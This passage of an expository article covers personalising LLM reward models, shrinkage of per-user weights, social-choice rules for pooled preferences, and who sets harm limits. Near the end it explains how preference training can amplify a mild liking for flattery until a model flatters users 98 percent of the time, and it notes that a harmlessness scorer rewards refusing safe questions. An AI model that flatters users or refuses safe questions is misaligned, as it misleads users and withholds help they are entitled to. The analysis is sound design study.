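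4. Repeat some pairs in the same session and others after a few weeks, with the two replies in reverse order.
5. Shrink each user's weights towards the shared weights.
6. Refit the weights and repeat step 2 whenever a scorer or the language model changes.

The two comparisons in step 2 answer different questions, and the combination shows what to do next.

| Own weights beat another user's | Own weights beat shared weights | Likely explanation | Action |
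|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No usable personal signal | Use the shared weights |
| Yes | No | Real differences, but noisy estimates | Shrink more or collect more choices |
| No | Yes | Shared weights are out of date | Refit the shared weights |
| Yes | Yes | Useful personal weights | Use them |

Testing whether a user's own weights predict their choices better than shared weights takes many held-out choices. If the two sets of weights predict different replies for 20 percent of pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.2/n) for n choices. That is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 choices and 0.45 for 10,000, so only the larger test could reliably detect a gain of 1 point. The true error is somewhat larger, because choices by the same person are not independent.

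Showing users the same pairs of replies again in the same session measures the noise in their choices, while repeating the pairs weeks later also captures any change in their tastes. If people pick the same reply 75 percent of the time within a session and 68 percent of the time after a month, only the 7-point drop suggests that their tastes have changed. Swapping the positions of the two replies on the repeat prevents someone who always picks the one on the left from looking consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people repeated ratings after a substantial delay, and every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. They were rating how similar two replies were, which may be easier to do consistently than saying which is better.

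The amount of shrinkage in step 5 depends on how uncertain the estimate is and how much users really differ. If s is the standard error of a user's fitted weight and τ is the standard deviation of the true weights across users, the shrunken weight is

shared weight + τ² / (τ² + s²) · (fitted weight − shared weight).

Suppose the leads on each component are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. With true weights of about 0.6 and 0.4, fifteen choices give a standard error of roughly 0.6 for each weight, and 150 choices give about 0.18. If the shared humour weight is 0.3, a user's fitted weight is 0.9 and τ is 0.2, then the shrunken weight is 0.36 after fifteen choices and 0.63 after 150. Well-chosen questions would reduce the number of choices needed, but a handful of answers should still change most users' weights only a little.

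The developer can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the fitted weights across users and subtracting the average s². If the result is zero or negative, the apparent differences between users are no larger than noise would produce, and everyone should get the shared weights. Users can still move the sliders themselves, and the system should treat a deliberate setting as an instruction rather than shrink it towards the average.

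## Deciding whose preferences count and who sets the limits

Personal weights let users decide how much each component counts. Rame and colleagues consider this fairer than leaving the trade-off to engineers, which is true of the weights themselves. But before a user sets any weights, someone has already decided which qualities get a component, whose choices train each scorer, which weights a new user starts with and how far anyone may change them. Personalisation therefore moves the problem of combining people's preferences to these earlier, less visible steps.

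### Disagreement inside a component

Suppose annotators compare pairs of jokes that differ only in sarcasm, and the developer pools their choices to train one humour scorer. Half always pick the sarcastic version and half the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference that fits a vote share of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an even split. Sarcasm then adds nothing to the humour score, and changing the weight on that score cannot make it reflect either group's preference about sarcasm.

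If 80 percent of annotators like sarcasm, it adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the humour reward. Users who like sarcasm can raise their humour weight, but those who dislike it would need a negative weight, and weights on the simplex cannot be negative. At best, they can set the humour weight to zero, which also removes the reward for every other kind of joke.

Eldagla and colleagues show how much banning negative weights can matter, using artificial users with sharply opposed tastes. A single reward component predicted 51 percent of the users' choices when weights could not be negative, about the same as guessing. It predicted 89 percent when weights could have either sign. Two components with non-negative weights also predicted 89 percent.

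Negative weights don't always help, though. Suppose the pooled scorer gives a plain answer 0, a gentle joke 1 and a sarcastic joke 2.39, and a user wants the gentle joke first, the plain answer second and the sarcastic joke last. A positive weight puts the sarcastic joke first and a negative weight puts the plain answer first, so the user needs a separate component for avoiding sarcasm. Suppose that component gives the sarcastic joke −1 and the other two answers 0, while the humour component gives both jokes 1 and the plain answer 0. Weighting sarcasm avoidance at 2/3 and humour at 1/3 then gives the gentle joke 0.33, the plain answer 0 and the sarcastic joke −0.33, which is the order the user wants.

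The developer has to notice the disagreement to know that such a component is needed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an evenly divided population from an indifferent one, but two can under mild conditions. If every annotator judges two sarcasm pairs, those who choose at random give matching answers half the time, while those who firmly like or dislike sarcasm give matching answers every time. This works only if the developer records who made each choice.

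*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) offers a check for data without such records. Its scorer returns a distribution of possible scores for each reply instead of one number, and a wide distribution is a sign that something other than the text affects people's choices. In one version, the text accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, 77 percent on the harmless part and 53 percent on the two together. Using separate components for helpfulness and harmlessness therefore removes much of the conflict, but more variation remains unexplained in the harmlessness data. Some of that variation may come from careless choices rather than real disagreement.

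The same distributions can make a pooled scorer more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. An ordinary scorer trained on both parts of HH-RLHF rated the harmful reply higher 25 percent of the time. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution reduced this to 13 percent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent.

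### Pooled training as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooled training ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another reply drawn at random. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scorer predicts for each reply y equals its actual average win rate:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z),

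where z runs over the possible opponents. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank the sarcastic joke first, the gentle joke second and the plain answer last. The other 40 percent rank the gentle joke first, the plain answer second and the sarcastic joke last. The sarcastic joke beats each alternative 60 percent of the time, so its Borda score is 0.6. The gentle joke beats the sarcastic one 40 percent of the time and the plain answer every time, for an average score of 0.7. The gentle joke therefore gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer the sarcastic one. With these two rankings, the sarcastic joke comes first only if more than two-thirds of annotators favour it.

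Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable replies over divisive ones, which critics say leads to blandness. Even a user who puts all the weight on a humour component may therefore get mild jokes.

Developers can change which reply wins without collecting new votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, many replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by the number of pairwise contests they win. The sarcastic joke wins both of its contests, so it now comes first.

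The choice of replies to compare can also change which one wins. If 70 percent of annotators favour sarcasm, the sarcastic joke leads the gentle one by 0.70 to 0.65. Adding a second plain answer that rewords the first raises the gentle joke's score to (0.3 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.77 and leaves the sarcastic joke at 0.70, so the gentle joke wins even though no annotator's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, although the developer still has to decide when two replies count as similar.

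The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly chosen pairs and a separate, unrestricted score for every reply. Real reward models are trained on only two replies to most prompts and have to generalise from other conversations. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores followed the Borda count closely in a simulation with simple numerical options. A large network trained on real conversations could depart from it, so the result is best read as describing what pooled training tends towards.

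### Strong preferences and false votes

A vote records which reply someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 percent of the total and each lose 1 point of value from reading about it, while the other 20 percent each gain 10. Including the information raises the average value by 1.2 points, but a scorer trained on everyone's votes lowers the reply's reward by 1.39, because 80 percent of users vote against it.

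Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone, however many are collected, cannot always reveal which reply has the higher average value. But they also warn that a system that follows the strongest preferences could end up serving extremists.

Halpern and colleagues report bounds, proved by Gölz and colleagues, on how much average value training can lose. The bounds depend on η, which measures how reliably annotators pick the reply they value more. In the worst case, the best available average value is at least about η times what pooled training achieves without a penalty, and at most on the order of η² times. Any method that gets one comparison from each annotator can lose a factor of about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback loses no more than about that. It skips the reward model and trains the language model towards a mix of replies that no other mix beats in a majority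 vote.

These bounds describe carefully constructed bad cases, so they don't show how much an ordinary system loses. They also concern the average over people. In the three-reply example, Nash learning always returns the sarcastic joke because a majority prefers it to each alternative, so 40 percent of people get the reply they like least.

Voting also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. The 60 percent who like sarcasm could claim to prefer the plain answer to the gentle joke. The gentle joke's Borda score would then fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and the sarcastic joke would win with 0.6. Users have no reason to misreport if their choices set only their own weights, but they do if the developer also uses those choices to retrain the shared scorers or set the default weights.

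### When a scorer contradicts everyone

If every reply can have its own score, training on pooled preferences at least respects unanimity, so a reply that everybody prefers to another gets the higher reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the reward is a linear function of fixed features of the reply. Training a linear reward can also fail to follow the majority, even when the majority's choices form a consistent ranking that a linear reward could reproduce. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many others.

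In a small example of this, all the annotators prefer clearer replies but care much more about sarcasm, which 60 percent of them like and 40 percent dislike. They judge three pairs of replies.

| Pair | First reply compared with the second | Pick the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points more sarcastic | 60% |
| 2 | 1 point more sarcastic, 1 point less clear | 60% |
| 3 | 0.1 points clearer | 100% |

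The best-fitting linear scorer gives each point of sarcasm a weight of about 0.11 and each point of clarity about −0.09, so it ranks the clearer reply in pair 3 lower even though everybody voted for it. Pair 1 has a large difference in sarcasm but only a 60 percent vote, which suggests that each point of sarcasm is worth little. The scorer can then fit the 60 percent vote in pair 2 only by giving clarity a negative weight. Pair 3 does little to correct this because its two replies are so similar.

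Ge and colleagues prove that such failures can occur but do not show how often they do. Most reward models learn their features during training, which gives them more flexibility to fit every vote. But Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to richer reward models. The linear assumption also nearly holds for LoRe and for Eldagla and colleagues' method, since both fit linear scores to the fixed output of an existing model.

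Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that respects both unanimous votes and consistent majorities. They also prove that any linear rule based only on majority votes must sometimes overrule a unanimous vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats both requirements as plainly desirable and examines the trade-offs of imposing them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most of this research treats the options as unrelated, and instead studies options at measurable distances from each other.

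It is hard to argue against following a unanimous preference, but the case for always following the majority is weaker. In the Pell Grant example, the majority's preference is consistent, and following it harms the low-income students. A developer who decides to always follow the majority has made a choice about fairness, even though the rule looks like a technical correction.

### Training for the least satisfied group

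Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward cannot suit groups with different preferences. Their lower bound on a group's loss grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. The proof assumes distinct groups, rewards that are linear in bounded features, and one group that stands out more than the rest. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but the basic point holds for any single model, however the developer trains it, because one reply cannot be best for two groups that want opposite replies to the same prompt.

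To measure the effect, they also used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with opposed preferences from the study by Jang and colleagues, and trained a single reward model on the groups' pooled choices. The first three columns show their results. The last column weights the two accuracies by group size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy over all users |
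|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than chance, yet its accuracy over all users is slightly higher than when the groups are equal in size. A developer who tests a reward model on a random sample of annotators would miss this, so accuracy has to be measured for each group.

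Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy follows an egalitarian principle: maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. It works as follows.

1. Assign each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's choices.
2. Retrain each group's reward model on the choices of its members, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Have the language model write replies, and find the group whose reward is lowest.
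4. Train the language model on that group's reward, then return to step 3.

With two groups of 30 simulated training users, the procedure sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the resulting model with the untrained one on 50 prompts. On the first pair of preferences, the max-min model won 57.5 percent of comparisons for one group and 60.0 percent for the other. A model trained with a single reward, learned from a 10 to 1 split between the groups, won 55.1 and 45.1 percent. But the max-min method learned from equal groups, so it is fairer to compare it with a single-reward model that did the same, which won 56.0 and 52.0 percent. With only 50 prompts, the 8-point advantage for the second group could be partly chance.

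In an earlier experiment with GPT-2, 80 percent of users wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the two wishes are compatible. When people disagree about sarcasm, the same method can at best produce a compromise, such as the gentle joke, whereas personalised replies could give each group its first choice.

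The method also has to compare satisfaction between groups, which reward scores measure poorly. A group whose members choose more consistently has more widely spread scores, so it can appear to gain or lose more than another group that cares just as much.

MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, also trains for the worst case, but it defines the worst case as a set of weights rather than a group of people. Its adversary might concentrate on a balance of harmlessness and humour that no user wants. It also cannot target users who dislike sarcasm, because no set of weights expresses that taste. If such a user asks for 40 percent humour, the model can earn a high weighted reward by replying sarcastically. The score for the worst-served weights may then improve even as the users who are served worst get worse replies. To check for this, the developer needs ratings from real users, averaged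 within groups that might be badly served.

### Who was asked

A scorer's annotators affect everyone who uses it, including users who set their own weights. Bai and colleagues recruited crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists their study among those that recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The shared helpfulness and harmlessness scorers learned from these crowdworkers' comparisons, so a user in any country who raises the harmlessness weight gets more of what the crowdworkers considered harmless.

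PRISM and Community Alignment reach more widely. PRISM's 1,500 participants average 20 per country, while Community Alignment's 15,000 came from five countries, an average of 3,000 each. If half the people in a country hold some preference, the standard error in estimating that share would be 11 percentage points for a random sample of 20 and 0.9 points for one of 3,000. PRISM is therefore better for discovering that people in many places disagree, and Community Alignment is better for measuring what people in a few places prefer. Neither total shows whether the participants are typical of their countries.

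Later filtering can reduce this breadth. Eldagla and colleagues used only the English part of Community Alignment, kept people with at least 50 usable comparisons, and sampled 200 of them. This was reasonable for testing whether a method can find personal weights, but a scorer trained on that sample would mostly represent prolific annotators who use English.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting with everyone the system affects (the stakeholders) and then choosing a smaller group to speak for them. The developer could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their votes. Stakeholders include people who never use the system, such as someone a user asks it to write about. They also include small children, who would need others to speak for them.

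The next decision is how to combine what the chosen people say, because the rule used can change the result. In one of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, 23 people rank three options, and three standard voting rules produce three different orders. They propose making this step explicit. In one version, a jury ranks the replies to each prompt, and a chosen voting rule combines the rankings into one, which the reward model then learns from. In another, a model learns to predict people's ratings from their characteristics, and the developer averages its predictions over a simulated population that resembles the stakeholders.

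The second version could correct for an unbalanced group of annotators, but it depends on predicting individuals accurately. The failure to find useful personal weights in PRISM and Community Alignment suggests this may be difficult. Predictions for a whole group may still be accurate enough, and the developer can check them against the preferences of people from that group who were not in the training data.

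### Choosing the components and the defaults

Conitzer and colleagues also describe a design close to weighted components. People rank replies and explain their rankings by how well each reply satisfies principles from a fixed menu. The system learns to score replies on each principle separately and then learns how to combine the scores, so the principles play the role of voters. Personal weights let each user choose how many votes each principle gets, but users can't give weight to a principle that isn't on the menu.

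Learning the components from data can still leave out preferences that few users hold, because the methods keep only the patterns that explain the most choices. If 2 percent of users dislike sarcasm and everyone else is indifferent to it, that dislike explains very little of the data and will probably not get a component. To find these missing preferences, a developer can ask users what they wish they could change and read the complaints of people who stop using the system. If users keep asking for something that no combination of weights can provide, the system needs a new component.

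The default weights decide what new users get, and what everyone gets if personal weights turn out not to help. The obvious default is an average, which can be taken over comparisons or over people. Eldagla and colleagues pool all comparisons, so people count in proportion to how many they made. If 10 users make 200 comparisons each and 90 users make 10 each, the first group supplies 69 percent of the data. LoRe's averaging within each person is better for a default that should represent users equally.

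Averaging users' preferences can also produce a weight that suits nobody, such as 0.4 for humour when half the users want 0.1 and half want 0.7. A menu of presets, such as the small portfolio of Kim and colleagues, would let each group choose something closer to what it wants. The developer should still publish the default, because some people will never open the menu.

### What users should be able to change

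Lee and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to make a bomb and sets harmlessness to 80 percent and helpfulness to 20 percent. With the same format, a user could set harmlessness to 0 percent and helpfulness to 100 percent. Whether the system should obey depends mostly on who would be harmed.

There is a good case for letting users decide about harmlessness too. A nurse asking about dangerous doses and a novelist writing a violent scene have legitimate reasons to want fewer warnings. The shared harmlessness scorer also mistakenly rewards refusing safe questions, and if the developer sets a minimum score on it, that error affects every user. If only a few people set the limits, they may also treat unfamiliar or unpopular views as harmful.

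One reason to limit personalisation is to protect third parties. The weights represent only the user's preferences, so a person whom the user wants to deceive or injure has no influence on the reply. More accurate personalisation increases the danger to that person because it serves the user's wishes better. The user's consent therefore doesn't justify removing protections for other people.

Users may also need protection. In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue that personalisation could make models more useful and less dominated by one culture. They also warn that it could reinforce users' biases, invade their privacy and exploit the vulnerable. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

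Training can amplify a mild preference, such as one for flattery, until it becomes a problem. Suppose a user picks the flattering reply over an equally good frank one 60 percent of the time. The fitted reward for the flattering reply is then higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the reference model writes both replies equally often, training with β = 0.1 raises the odds of flattery to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the user would get the flattering reply 98 percent of the time. The same calculation applies to replies that agree with a user's political views. Developers can reduce the effect by raising β or by excluding such qualities from the components whose weights they infer from users' choices.

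One reasonable objection to this kind of protection is that adults may prefer an agreeable model, and a developer who overrides their choices is claiming to know their interests better than they do. Conitzer and colleagues raise a related worry, that correcting people's feedback for supposed irrationality could become a way to remove inconvenient opinions. For qualities that mainly affect the user, a sensible compromise is to make the model frank by default and let users change that setting deliberately, without inferring from their clicks that they want flattery. This gives less protection against a bad decision made in a crisis, so signs of serious risk should override the setting.

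| Quality | Who mainly bears the cost | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|
| Humour, length, formality | The user, immediately | Free choice, with weights inferred from choices |
| Flattery, agreement with the user's views | The user, over time | Deliberate choice only, with frankness as the default |
| Help with harming other people | People outside the conversation | A limit that no user can change |

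A limit on harmful replies has to apply to the harmlessness of each reply, whether through constrained training or a separate check before the user sees it. A minimum weight on harmlessness is not enough, because a dangerous reply can still have a higher total than a safe one. With a harmlessness weight of 0.3 and a helpfulness weight of 0.7, a dangerous reply that scores 3 points higher on helpfulness and 5 points lower on harmlessness has a total 0.6 higher.

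Someone must still choose the level. If a panel sets it by averaging votes on a scale from 0 to 10, its members have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example about ratings that also applies here. One person wants 3 and two others want 6, so honest votes average 5. By voting 0, the first person pulls the average down to 4. The median is 6 in both cases, so using it instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate.

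Large developers' published rules divide control in a similar way. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets businesses that build on Claude change many defaults, and lets users adjust them further within the limits those businesses set. Users can ask for blunt feedback or crude language, for example, but a short list of prohibitions applies to everyone. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by authority, so a user can change the default tone but cannot override higher-level rules.

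Both documents rely on written instructions, and neither describes combining reward components with weights that vary by user. Meta came closer in 2023, when it trained Llama 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but it combined their scores by the same rule for everyone.
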